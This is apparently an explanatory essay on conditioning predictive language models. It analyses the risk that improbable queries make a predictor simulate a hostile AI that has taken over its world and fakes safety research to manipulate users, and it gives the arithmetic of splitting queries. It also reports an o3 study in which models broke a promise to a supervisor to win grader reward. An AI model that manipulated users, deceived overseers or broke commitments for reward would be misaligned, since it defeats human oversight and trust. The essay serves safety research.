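# Chaining many mildly improbable queries to a predictive AI model

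## What a predictor query is and why a single one is limited

A predictive AI model estimates which observations, usually pieces of text, would follow those a user supplies. Developers first train every large language model to predict what comes next in a huge collection of documents, and only afterwards train it to be an assistant. A model that only estimates what would follow is called a *predictor*. Predictors interest AI safety researchers because they pursue no goal in the world, yet someone who asks one to predict the text of a good piece of research might get a good piece of research.

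The most valuable documents tend to be improbable. For example, nobody has written the solution to an unsolved problem, so when a user tells a predictor to assume that the solution exists, the prediction depends on where the solution supposedly came from. One possible source is a powerful and hostile AI. Some researchers have therefore considered a *chain* of queries, each with a premise that is only slightly unusual. The user combines the answers or passes them from one query to the next.

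### Conditions and hidden states

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of how such queries work. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training data, in which people write things, some of that writing reaches the internet, and a developer collects and filters it. The data depend on hidden states of the world, such as who wrote a page, when, and why. Given some observations, the predictor infers the hidden states that would best explain them, then uses those states to predict what the camera would show next. This comparison describes how a good predictor would behave, without assuming any particular internal mechanism.

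A *condition* is the observation that a query tells the predictor to assume. The user can impose one by prompting (placing text before the gap the model fills) or by training the model further on suitable examples. A condition changes what the model predicts about the past as well as the future. For example, if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday.

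A predictor's inferences depend on the information it already has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model given the news that Evan Hubinger is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. If the model has little information about him, it might infer that he wants to live near his family. If its data includes the fact that he grew up in the Bay Area, it would need another explanation, perhaps an earthquake.

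*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives a more dramatic example: a prompt that announces an asteroid strike and then introduces the last public broadcast before it. A strong predictor would account for how society had changed by then and when communications would fail. The post also stresses that a condition ranks outcomes by likelihood, not by how well they serve a purpose. A request for a great many paperclips produces a prediction of someone buying them in a shop, because that is how people usually get them.

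A user can condition a predictive model only on observations. The user cannot stipulate that an honest human wrote the answer, only supply text that makes an honest human author likely. Hubinger and colleagues ran into a mild form of this limit with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. When they gave the model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), it continued with a short essay explaining that no single solution exists, which is a fair guess at what a page with that title would contain. When they added the words "ARC Technical Report", after a research group in the field, the model wrote the introduction to a report that claimed to present a full solution. They could not tell whether the added words had also led the model to produce its best attempt at a solution.

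### How better output changes the author

Suppose a predictor is conditioned on an exceptionally strong game of chess. Hubinger and colleagues point out that in 1990 the most likely explanation would have been two exceptional human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. The condition is the same in both years, but the plausible players have changed, so asking for a stronger game now makes the predictor more likely to attribute it to a computer rather than a person.

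Something similar happened with an ordinary piece of prose. A GPT-3.5 model, asked for an article on the future of AI, produced several bland paragraphs, ending with a statement that an AI writer had written them. When the byline came at the top instead, the model filled in "Sophia". This is weak evidence, because the model had already had some training as an assistant, and because bylines at the end of an article may be more common in machine-written texts.

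An AI author is dangerous if it wants to manipulate its readers, which a chess engine does not. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (james.lucassen and evhub, 2022) describes a hypothetical AI that has already taken over its world and expects people in other possible worlds to query predictors about worlds like its own. It spends a thousand years producing fake safety research, using few of its resources, so that those people will copy the result and build an AI to its design. A *manipulated world* is a predicted world in which a hidden, hostile AI has arranged the observations, and a *natural world* is one in which no such AI has shaped the text.

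This matters even if the predictor is not a superintelligence. Hubinger and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a human researcher trying his best to do what a malign superintelligence would do. Taking his advice would be unwise even though he is only human. The problem can also arise without any such AI in the training data, as long as the predictor gives some probability to one existing.

### The single-query rule

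A short calculation shows how much a condition raises the danger. Let n be the probability that the predictor assigns to a natural world before the user imposes any condition. The *prior odds* of a manipulated world against a natural one are then r = (1 − n)/n. Let x be the probability of the condition in a natural world.

Now assume that a manipulated world would meet any condition with certainty. The hostile AI, on this assumption, foresees what people will ask predictors to assume and has the power to make its world match. Imposing the condition then keeps only a fraction x of the natural possibilities and all of the manipulated ones. The weight left on natural worlds is nx, the weight left on manipulated worlds is 1 − n, and so

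probability of a natural world, given the condition = nx / (nx + 1 − n).

Dividing the remaining weights, 1 − n by nx, gives the odds of manipulation, which equal r/x. The single-query rule is therefore that a condition of probability x multiplies the odds of manipulation by 1/x.

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that r is one in a million, so there is one manipulated world for every million natural ones. A research group wants a report that solves a hard problem, and only one in a million natural worlds contains such a report. If the group conditions on the report existing, one natural world and the manipulated one remain, so the report is equally likely to have come from either.

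| Probability of the condition in a natural world | Odds, manipulated to natural | Chance of a manipulated world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The proposed alternative is to break the report into six parts, each of which appears in one natural world in ten. If the parts are independent, the whole report appears in one natural world in a million. A query for one part leaves 100,000 natural worlds against the manipulated one. Six such queries replace one large risk with six small ones. This lowers the total risk only while each condition stays mildly improbable, which it may not if earlier answers become part of later queries.

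Hubinger and colleagues conclude that if a condition is less probable than the predictor's baseline probability that a malign superintelligence already exists, the predictor should be expected to return that superintelligence's output. To keep the chance of manipulation below 1%, a user has to choose conditions at least about a hundred times as probable as that baseline. Hubinger and colleagues add that this minimum probability falls accordingly if a manipulator would meet the condition only some of the time.

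james.lucassen and evhub draw the outer limit differently, by comparing a query with whatever else the group could do. After the condition, the odds of a natural world are x/r. Even if every natural answer led to success, the query would be worse than the alternative once x/r fell below the alternative's own odds of success. With r at one in a million and another plan that has odds of one to three, no condition rarer than one in three million could be worth imposing. They do not recommend going anywhere near this limit, because doing so would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

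Adding a condition that makes powerful AI less likely does not lower the floor. Hubinger and colleagues consider several such conditions, including a disaster that destroys chip factories, a long slump in AI research, and a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive. These reduce the chance that someone builds a hostile AI during the predicted period. The ratio r/x does not include that danger, which grows with the length of history the query covers, so predicting ten years may be fine when predicting a thousand would not be. The conditions do nothing about an AI that is already present and able to fake the news reports. They are also improbable themselves, so adding them brings the query closer to the floor.

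A predictor that sees a surprisingly good piece of research might infer a natural explanation, such as a world in which the field is further along and nobody is manipulating events. Hubinger and colleagues allow that this could limit how improbable the condition is. Since x covers every natural route to the observation, any such explanation helps the user.

However, r and x are the predictor's estimates, and the user may misjudge them. A model with a good grasp of international politics might rate a nuclear war far less likely than its users do, which would put them much nearer the floor than they supposed. One in a million is also an optimistic value for r. Hubinger and colleagues think the baseline could be quite high by the time powerful predictors exist, if only because of uncertainty about what other laboratories have built. james.lucassen and evhub plot their results for values of n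 from 0.01 to 0.99 and leave open whether anyone can safely measure the real value. At n = 0.99, r is about one in a hundred, and a single part with a one-in-ten probability already brings the odds of manipulation to about one in ten.

A second limit may arise because a predictor might give some weight to the hypothesis that its data come from a simulation, whose operators could make anything happen next. Improbable conditions make this hypothesis more likely for the same reason that they make a hidden AI more likely. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any choice of condition can fix this, because whatever the user conditions on could also happen in the simulation. They would prefer a predictor that considers only physical processes of data collection, and they expect that confirming a model does so would require tools for inspecting its internals.

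### The "max human" limit

Even with r close to zero, a predictor of humans can supply only work that humans could do. It can portray people more able than any in its training data, which is its advantage over a model trained only to imitate particular people. Hubinger and colleagues call this limit "max human", and it includes any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, for example five years. Beyond that limit, the condition makes it almost certain that the predicted author is an AI. The researchers accept that their approach stops working at some level of capability, and hope that work done below the limit would help people align more capable models.

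The predictor's own ability is often the tighter constraint. If a model cannot write a brilliant proof, conditioning on one yields only the model's ordinary best effort and raises the probability that the author is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions in order of decreasing probability, measuring how the output improves down the list, and stopping where it no longer improves. In the running example, if a one-in-a-thousand condition produces no better a section than a one-in-ten condition, using the less probable condition multiplies the odds of manipulation by a hundred for no gain.

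### Whether present models are predictors

All of this applies to predictors, but the models people use in 2026 have had a great deal of training beyond prediction. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs score well. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible but uncertain that a model would still be a predictor after such training, with the training acting as one more condition ("predict what a helpful assistant would write"). They thought it might instead become something else, perhaps an agent with aims of its own, in which case none of their methods for keeping it safe would apply.

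The evidence on pre-training, the initial stage of pure prediction, has been encouraging. In a 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger judged that pre-training had continued to produce predictors rather than agents as models grew substantially. He cut his estimate of the chance that this stage produces a catastrophic problem from 5–10% to 1–5%. He worried more about reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. He thought that relatively small amounts of reinforcement learning bring out a character the model can already portray, and that this still largely described models at the time. In his view, enough training on long tasks would probably create coherent agents instead.

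In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend a moderate version of the predictor view. They argue that a pre-trained model can simulate many characters, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A trained model often still behaves like a predictor outside the format of a conversation. For example, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without that format, it continued the request as if it were part of a data file.

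In one test, however, Marks and colleagues described a coin toss that would decide whether an AI did a probability exercise or helped to poison a city's water supply, and had the model predict the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted heads, which led to the harmless task, 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. The lean towards the preferred task held across many versions of the experiment, while the underlying pre-trained model typically gave each side about half. An AI's preferences don't affect a fair coin, so the model was clearly not just predicting the toss. Marks and colleagues conclude that the strict view of later training as conditioning is somewhat too strong.

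A more troubling departure appears in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two. The researchers then gave the models a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish only by breaking the promise.

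The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's supposed preference also had a growing effect during the run on harmless coding-style questions, averaged over 14 evaluations, while behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

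Højmark and colleagues tested intermediate versions of o3, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they used. Their result is also compatible with the model being a kind of predictor that has settled on portraying a character who cares about grades. But someone who asks such a model for a section of a research report may get the text that would score well, which can differ from what a competent researcher would have written.

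If a model is not a predictor, r and x no longer describe it. Any bad aim is then in the model itself, not in a hostile author that an improbable request leads it to predict. That aim can shape the answer to every query in the chain, so keeping the queries mild gives no protection. Chaining still has practical uses, because a small task is easier to check than a large one and a user can limit what each query reveals and where its answer goes. Experiments in which people and trained language models work on divided tasks are relevant to these uses whether or not the model is a predictor. The r/x arithmetic applies most directly to pre-trained models, and it applies to their more heavily trained successors only to the extent that the later training acts as a condition.

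## Deciding between one improbable query and several milder ones

A group with a two-step task can ask a predictor for both steps in one query, ask for each step in a separate query, or do some of the work itself. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* gives a formula for each option. James Lucassen, the post's first author, based them on the single-query rule that a condition of probability x multiplies the odds of manipulation by 1/x.

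### Five ways to carry out a two-step plan

Let x1 and x2 be the probabilities that the two steps succeed. Lucassen uses each number both as the group's chance of success if it attempts the step in real life and as the chance that the step succeeds in a natural world. A query that assumes success therefore returns a working result whenever the predicted world is natural. If the predicted world is manipulated, the group loses immediately. The formulas also assume that the group's own world contains no such AI, since otherwise the group has already lost, whatever it does.

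The table below gives the chances that the whole plan works, where n is the probability the predictor assigns to a natural world. The last two columns set n at 0.99, so one world in a hundred is manipulated.

| Approach | Chance of success | x1 = 0.9, x2 = 0.1 | x1 = 0.1, x2 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for both steps in one query | nx1x2 / (nx1x2 + 1 − n) | 0.899 | 0.50 |
| Ask for each step separately | nx1 / (nx1 + 1 − n) × nx2 / (nx2 + 1 − n) | 0.898 | 0.82 |
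| Ask for step 1, do step 2 | nx1 / (nx1 + 1 − n) × x2 | 0.099 | 0.09 |
| Do step 1, ask for step 2 | x1 × nx2 / (nx2 + 1 − n) | 0.817 | 0.09 |
| Do both steps | x1x2 | 0.090 | 0.01 |

If one step is easy and the other is hard, as in the post's example, splitting the query makes almost no difference to the group's chance of success. If both steps are hard, splitting raises that chance from about 50% to more than 80%.

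A simple criterion explains both results. Dividing the top and bottom of each fraction by n, and writing r for the prior odds (1 − n)/n, gives

one query: x1x2 / (x1x2 + r)

separate queries: x1x2 / ((x1 + r)(x2 + r)).

The numerators are equal, so the option with the smaller denominator is better. The second denominator multiplies out to x1x2 + r(x1 + x2 + r), which is smaller than x1x2 + r exactly when

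x1 + x2 + r < 1.

At n = 0.99, r is about 0.01. For the easy and hard steps, the sum is 1.01, so a single query is very slightly better. For the two hard steps, it is 0.21, so separate queries are clearly better.

When r is small, one query carries a risk of about r/(x1x2), while two separate queries carry about r/x1 + r/x2, which is the first figure multiplied by x1 + x2. Separate queries expose the group to a manipulator twice, but each time many more natural worlds outweigh the manipulated ones. If one step is nearly certain to succeed, removing it from the hard query barely raises the probability of that query's condition, so the group takes on a second risk for little benefit.

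The group should carry out both steps itself, rather than make a single query, only when x1x2 + r is more than 1. At n = 0.99, this requires a plan with about a 99% chance of working. If n is one half or lower, r is at least 1 and carrying out the plan is always better. Lucassen plotted the best choice for several values of n. Wherever prediction was worthwhile, separate queries were best for poor plans, one query for middling plans and execution for good ones. In 2022 he thought that predicting a plan was probably better than carrying it out, unless the predictor had to learn from data recent enough to push n below one half.

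### Why doing half the work can be worse

The formulas give a higher risk for asking for only the hard step and doing the easy one in real life than for asking for both, even though asking for only the hard step makes the condition more probable. Suppose the predictor has 10,000 possible worlds, 9,900 natural and 100 manipulated. The hard step succeeds in 990 of the natural worlds, and both steps succeed in 891.

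If the group asks for both steps, it draws from 891 natural worlds and 100 manipulated ones, and succeeds 90% of the time. If it asks for the hard step alone, it draws from 990 natural worlds and the same 100 manipulated ones, which is slightly safer. But it must then do the easy step itself, which fails one time in ten, leaving 891 good outcomes out of 1,090, or 82%. The success rate is lower because the draw includes the 99 natural worlds in which the easy step fails. Asking for both steps excludes those worlds by conditioning on success.

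Lucassen calls this result strange, and it depends on treating a failed attempt as final. A research group that writes a poor section of a report can usually notice and write another, so its chance of eventually succeeding may be far higher than its chance on one try. He says the formulas are better suited to plans that do harm when they fail than to plans whose main danger is running out of time.

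For the second sort of plan, Lucassen gives the example of a group that expects to solve the alignment problem in 35 years and expects very powerful AI in 25, with a standard deviation of five years on each estimate. If the two dates are independent, the solution comes first about 8% of the time. Queries that saved ten years of work would raise that to 50%, before subtracting the risk of manipulation, which hurts the group only in futures where it would otherwise have succeeded. In this case, Lucassen advises adding queries until their risk outweighs the time they save. Each query should cover as much work as possible without predicting so long a period that someone in the predicted world builds a hostile AI.

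### Splitting the six-part report

In the earlier example of a six-section report, where r is one in a million, a single query has an even chance of returning a manipulator's work, while six separate queries have a combined chance of about 6 in 100,000.

If splitting into six helps so much, a group might wonder whether to split further. The table shows the same one-in-a-million report divided into different numbers of equally improbable parts.

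| Number of parts | Probability of each part | Chance that at least one answer is manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 0.03% |
| 6 | 1 in 10 | 0.006% |
| 12 | about 1 in 3 | 0.004% |
| 30 | about 1 in 1.6 | 0.005% |
| 100 | about 1 in 1.15 | 0.011% |

Splitting the improbable query into a few parts gives nearly all the benefit. The total risk is lowest at about 14 parts and then rises, because even a query with a near-certain condition has a risk of about r.

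Real parts would not be equally improbable, and the rarest one adds the most risk. Suppose five of the six sections each have a probability of one in ten, and the sixth has a probability of one in a thousand. The total risk is then about 0.1%, and the sixth section accounts for 95% of it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a similar concentration of risk in deployed language models. It calculates the chance of at least one bad output by multiplying each query's chance of going well and subtracting the product from 1, and it notes that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to go wrong. The bad outputs in that paper come from a trained model's own misbehavior rather than from a predicted manipulator, but the calculation is the same. A group with spare effort should use it to divide the rarest part.

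Splitting helps most when the parts succeed independently, but this assumption is harder to satisfy. If a single insight would give researchers all six sections, then any natural world with one section probably has the others too, and the whole report might appear in nearly one world in ten. One query for the report would then have a risk of about 1 in 100,000, and splitting it would multiply the risk by six for no benefit. For two steps, separate queries are better only if the probability of both succeeding together is below x1x2/(x1 + x2 + r). With two one-in-ten steps and n at 0.99, the threshold is just under 5%, so a single query is better once success at one step makes success at the other about 50% likely. The sections of a solution to a hard problem could easily be that closely linked.

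The calculation also assumes that r and the x values are known, but there is some reason to doubt that anyone could know them precisely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often safety-trained chat models give a harmful answer to a particular request, and found that an innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. A chat model's rate of harmful answers is not the same as a predictor's belief about who wrote a text. Still, if wording has anything like this effect on x, a group's estimate for one version of a query may be badly wrong for another.

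Splitting the query at least limits the damage from such errors. If every section in the example is ten times less probable than the group thinks, the risk of six separate queries rises from 0.006% to 0.06%. But the probability of the whole report falls by a factor of a million, so a single query for it would almost certainly return a manipulator's work.

Finally, every formula for separate queries assumes that no query contains another query's answer. If a later prompt includes an earlier answer, the model also conditions on that answer, and the whole condition may be far less probable than the section being requested.

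### How many queries a group can afford

Another reason Hubinger and colleagues propose parallel queries is to avoid predicting long periods in which someone might build a hostile AI. A group could split the problem among many queries that each cover a short period, then combine the results. This works only for research that people can do in parallel, because it adds to the total amount of work without giving any one line of thought more time to develop.

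The cost is that small risks add up. If each query has a probability p of returning a manipulator's work, and the queries are independent, the chance of at least one such answer among N queries is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at roughly 1/p queries, where p is the chance that a single query returns a bad answer. A group that runs this many queries should expect one bad answer on average. Its chance of getting at least one is about 63%, not 100%, because some groups would get none and others would get two or more. For the sections of the example report, p is 1 in 100,000, so a group could run a thousand such queries with a total risk of about 1%. At 5,000 queries a day, it would reach the limit in 20 days.

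By the 1/p limit, a bad answer has become likely, which is far too late to stop if a single bad answer is enough to cause disaster. A group that will accept a total risk of 1% can run only about one hundredth as many queries. Lucassen adds that a group has more to lose after each query it gets through unharmed, so at some point it does better to stop and work with what it has.

Queries can also affect one another through the real world. Hubinger and colleagues point out that when people act on a predictor's advice in unusual ways, a later predictor may learn about those actions and assign a slightly higher probability to a manipulator being present. This raises r for everyone who uses such a model, including groups not involved in the earlier queries. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer a few actions with broad effects to many with narrow ones, and would choose actions partly for how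 reasonable they look.

### When the risks are correlated

The formula treats each query as an independent draw. Whether that is right depends on whose uncertainty p describes. Suppose a group thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a query will return a manipulative AI's work. The predictor itself might be uncertain, in which case each query carries a separate 1 in 1,000 chance. Or the predictor might have inferred from its data whether such an AI exists, so that only the group is uncertain. In that case, Hubinger and colleagues explain, either all the answers come from a manipulator or none do, so a thousand queries are no more dangerous than one.

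In an intermediate case, the group might think there is a 90% chance that the predictor has ruled out a manipulator and a 10% chance that it gives a manipulated world one time in a hundred. The average risk of a single query is again 1 in 1,000, but the total risk grows differently as queries are added.

| What the group believes about the predictor | 1 query | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
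| It gives a manipulated world 1 time in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10% likely to give one 1 time in 100, otherwise never | 0.1% | 6.3% | 10% |
| 0.1% likely to give one every time, otherwise never | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

So a group that knows only the average risk of a query can't calculate the risk of many. The same mathematics appears in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), which studies language models' repeated attempts at a task. On any one mathematics problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over problems with very different success rates, it fell much more slowly, following a power law. Repetition achieves little on a problem that a model almost never solves, just as it adds little danger when the predictor almost never simulates a manipulator.

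Some evidence suggests that language models' ordinary mistakes are correlated. *MortarBench* (2026), a set of questions about mortgage applications, includes two versions of each question with different documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got the second version wrong 67.2% of the time after getting the first wrong, compared with 9.9% after getting it right. Across seven models, an error on one version made an error on the other between 3 and 10.7 times as likely. *MortarBench* attributes most errors to settled false beliefs rather than chance, although some of the effect may reflect differences in difficulty between questions. The tests used trained assistants and near-copies of the same question, so the result is at most a hint about how a predictor would treat six different sections of a report.

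Lucassen expects the correlation to help users, because a strong predictor should be much less uncertain about the state of the world than they are. Once users have seen one of its answers, they can expect later ones to be similar. But he also argues that a hidden AI would try to remove this advantage.

His argument starts from the fact that the predictor's only information about the world is its training data. Suppose that a hostile AI exists in one possible world in a thousand. If it leaves clear traces on the internet, the training data shows whether it exists, and the user faces a total risk of 1 in 1,000 however many queries they run. If it leaves no traces, the training data doesn't distinguish worlds with the AI from worlds without it. The predictor then always assigns it a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a user who runs a thousand queries has a 63% chance of drawing a manipulated world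 at least once. Hiding therefore doesn't change the AI's average chance of appearing in a single query, but it greatly raises the chance that the AI appears in at least one of many.

This strategy is limited because the AI cannot stay completely hidden. To appear in the answers, it must arrange events to match the conditions that people will impose, and those interventions might leave evidence. Lucassen considers it a key open question how much a predictor could reduce its uncertainty about an AI that interferes in this way but otherwise conceals itself. Until someone answers that question, a cautious group would treat its queries as independent, which gives the highest estimate of total risk if a single bad answer is fatal.

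Hubinger and colleagues suggest running several similar queries and taking the most common result, so that natural answers outnumber an occasional manipulated one. This makes a long series of queries safer only if the group can receive the discarded answers without harm. It would not help if the predicted AI used its answer to attack the computers running the model.

### If one bad answer is not enough

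Lucassen's assumption that a single manipulated answer means defeat is deliberately severe. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead make a safety argument about harms that a single mistaken estimate is unlikely to cause. Their proposed predictor estimates how probable statements are, and it learns from ordinary documents as records of what people said rather than as facts. A separate check uses the predictor's own estimates of harm to block dangerous outputs. To cause one of the harms the argument covers, the predictor would usually have to underestimate danger many times, over many queries or users, in ways that fit together. They argue that few possible predictors would make such coordinated errors, and that training which never rewards the real-world effects of a prediction does not particularly favor them. The predictor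 also keeps no memory between queries, which would make it harder to carry out a plan that depends on remembering earlier answers.

The value of splitting depends heavily on how many sections a manipulator needs to do damage. In the six-part report, the chance that at least one section is manipulated is about 6 in 100,000. If the manipulator needed two sections and the queries were independent, the chance of damage would fall to about 1.5 in a billion. Correlation would then increase the risk. If the predictor is certain about its world, all six sections come from a manipulator or none do, so the risk is 1 in 100,000 whether the manipulator needs one section or all six.

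Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on what the group asks for. A manipulator can do little with a single probability. A long section of a research report can contain a flawed design or a program that someone will run, so Lucassen's assumption seems safer for that kind of request. Bengio and colleagues also limit their result to one predictor. They leave open whether it holds when several predictors interact, and they do not cover the safety of programs that use a predictor to act in the world.

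### Choosing conditions at random

All these figures assume that a manipulator meets every condition with certainty, which Hubinger and colleagues think is clearly not quite true. In a comment under *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn, one of Hubinger's co-authors, proposed a way for users to exploit this. If a manipulator meets the condition with probability g, imposing it multiplies the odds of manipulation by g/x instead of 1/x. A group could draw up ten equally good conditions and choose one at random. The manipulator could prepare for only one of them, so g would be at most one tenth. Jermyn's example was a thousand weather patterns that would each push a predicted world's politics in a useful direction.

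Lucassen replied with an example in which choosing the condition at random gains the group nothing. Conditioning on a helpful event with a probability of one in four multiplies the odds of manipulation by four. If the group instead picks one of four such events by lot, a manipulator guesses correctly one time in four, which is also how often the event happens naturally, so the odds do not change. But this works only if the four events are mutually exclusive, since otherwise the manipulator could bring about several at once. Four mutually exclusive events, each with a probability of one in four, cover every possibility, so one of them would have happened anyway and the group would have had the same help without imposing any condition.

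He then reduced the probability of each event to one in eight. The manipulator still guesses correctly one time in four, so a random choice multiplies the odds of manipulation by two. The chance that one of the four events happens is one half, so a group that conditioned on "one of these four events happens" would also multiply the odds by two. Choosing at random is therefore equivalent to using a weaker condition. In general, for k mutually exclusive events, each with probability x, both methods multiply the odds by 1/(kx).

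Jermyn accepted the point and concluded that a group should use the least specific condition that achieves its purpose. The post gives similar advice. Thinking through a detailed scenario helps to estimate its probability, but including unnecessary details in the query only adds to the risk. For example, a request for a section that solves a subproblem should not specify which laboratory wrote the section unless that improves the answer.

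Random choice might still be useful, because it may be hard to write a prompt that means "one of these four events happened" without describing a particular one. Picking one of four ordinary prompts at random would have the same effect on the odds, as long as the manipulator could not predict the pick. Lucassen also wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on random conditions, because there might be more complicated cases in which they provide a benefit with no tradeoff.

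## Splitting a task into parts that ordinary queries can answer

Dividing a task lowers the risk of manipulation only if a model can answer the parts and those answers can be combined to complete the task. Theory gives two reasons to expect this for many tasks. A model can do more computation in several steps than in one, and it can connect facts that never appeared together in its training data.

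### What extra steps add

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. But if the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result when choosing later tokens. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the network's depth limits how many operations it can do in sequence, and writing T intermediate steps raises that number to T.

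Suppose a user lists several hundred swaps among five cups and asks for the final order. A person would update the order after every swap. A transformer of fixed depth can answer such questions for lists of every length if it writes down the order after each swap, but computer scientists widely conjecture that none can do so if it must answer immediately.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of intermediate tokens affects what a transformer can compute. In the table, m is the length of the input, and the limits in the first two rows assume standard conjectures about computation.

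| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within a small class called TC⁰, which excludes tracking the cups |
| Proportional to log m | At most slightly more, and still not whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Proportional to m | Every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the cups |
| Proportional to m² | The one-way street problem |
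| Any fixed power of m | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of m |

To prove the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine. Conversely, a computer can reproduce the transformer's work in time that grows roughly as the square of the number of tokens. Written steps are therefore a resource much like running time, and a few of them add little when the input is long. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help solve.

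In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that transformers can solve more problems as they generate more tokens. For instance, some problems require more than a number of tokens proportional to m but can be solved with a number proportional to m^1.01. A coarse version of the result follows from comparing transformers with computers. A computer can do in t³ time anything that a transformer does with t tokens, a computer with t⁹ time can solve strictly more problems, and a transformer with t⁹ tokens can match that computer. A transformer can therefore solve more problems with t⁹ tokens than with t. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues pad the input with filler symbols, so that a number of tokens that is large relative to the original input is small relative to the padded one. If slightly more tokens ever failed to make more problems solvable,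 padding would extend that equality to larger and larger numbers of tokens until it contradicted the coarse result.

These theorems show what some transformer could do, but training may not find that transformer. They also apply to a model that can read everything it has written so far. A chain of separate queries can provide the same extra steps if a *scaffold*, the program or person running the chain, passes each intermediate result to the next query. In the cups example, each query would contain only the current order and the next swap.

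The limit on sequential work matters particularly for predictors because a condition can stipulate any amount of thinking. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of showing a predictor that a researcher has started a project and asking what the researcher has produced a year later. The year passes only in the predicted world, so the model still has to work out the result in the computation it does while writing the answer. That may be far too little if the research depended on a long sequence of discoveries. Asking for the researcher's notes along the way lets the model do more computation before it gives the result. Hubinger and colleagues add that more steps don't make the reasoning more trustworthy. The user still has to know what kind of reasoner the model is predicting at each step.

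### Connecting facts that never appear together

The other reason for taking several steps concerns the training data. A page about France names its capital, and a page about Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages about France describe the climate of its capital. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, use this example to argue that reasoning helps when training data comes in overlapping local clusters. A model can learn the relation between A and B from one cluster and between B and C from another. If A affects C only through B, it can then combine them:

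P(C given A) = sum over the values of B of P(C given B) × P(B given A).

For example, let A, B and C each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose that each variable matches the one before it 90% of the time. If A is 1, then C is 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that has never encountered A and C together can do no better than 0.5 when estimating C directly from A. If it has learned each link slightly too weakly, at 86% instead of 90%, chaining the links gives 0.76, which is much closer to 0.82. Prystawski and colleagues proved that chaining reduces the error for an idealized learner that sees only neighboring pairs from a line of variables.

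They then tested the idea on transformers trained from scratch. They generated 100 random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables and kept the 10 best suited to the test. For each network, they chose 25 pairs of variables that strongly influenced each other without being directly linked, and made sure no training example contained both variables in a pair. The training set for each network had a million examples, each listing the values of a few variables from one neighborhood. They trained a model with about 33 million parameters on 922 million tokens of this data.

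Each model estimated the probability of one variable in a held-out pair given the other, either directly or after writing down values for other variables. Estimates of the second kind were averaged over ten attempts. Writing down intermediate variables made the estimates significantly more accurate. Models that chose these variables themselves did about as well as models that were given the ideal ones, but irrelevant variables didn't help. Without intermediate steps, the models tended to base their estimates on how common the answer was overall.

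The benefit of intermediate steps depended on the training data. They made no substantial difference when training examples contained nearly all the variables. When the neighborhoods came from the wrong network, variables that appeared together had little influence on each other, so the models had no reliable links to chain. Intermediate steps were also unnecessary for pairs that had appeared together in the local training data, where immediate answers were almost perfect. With reasoning, a model trained on local data reached its final accuracy after about 200 million tokens, while a model trained on complete examples, including the held-out pairs, needed about 650 million to match it without reasoning.

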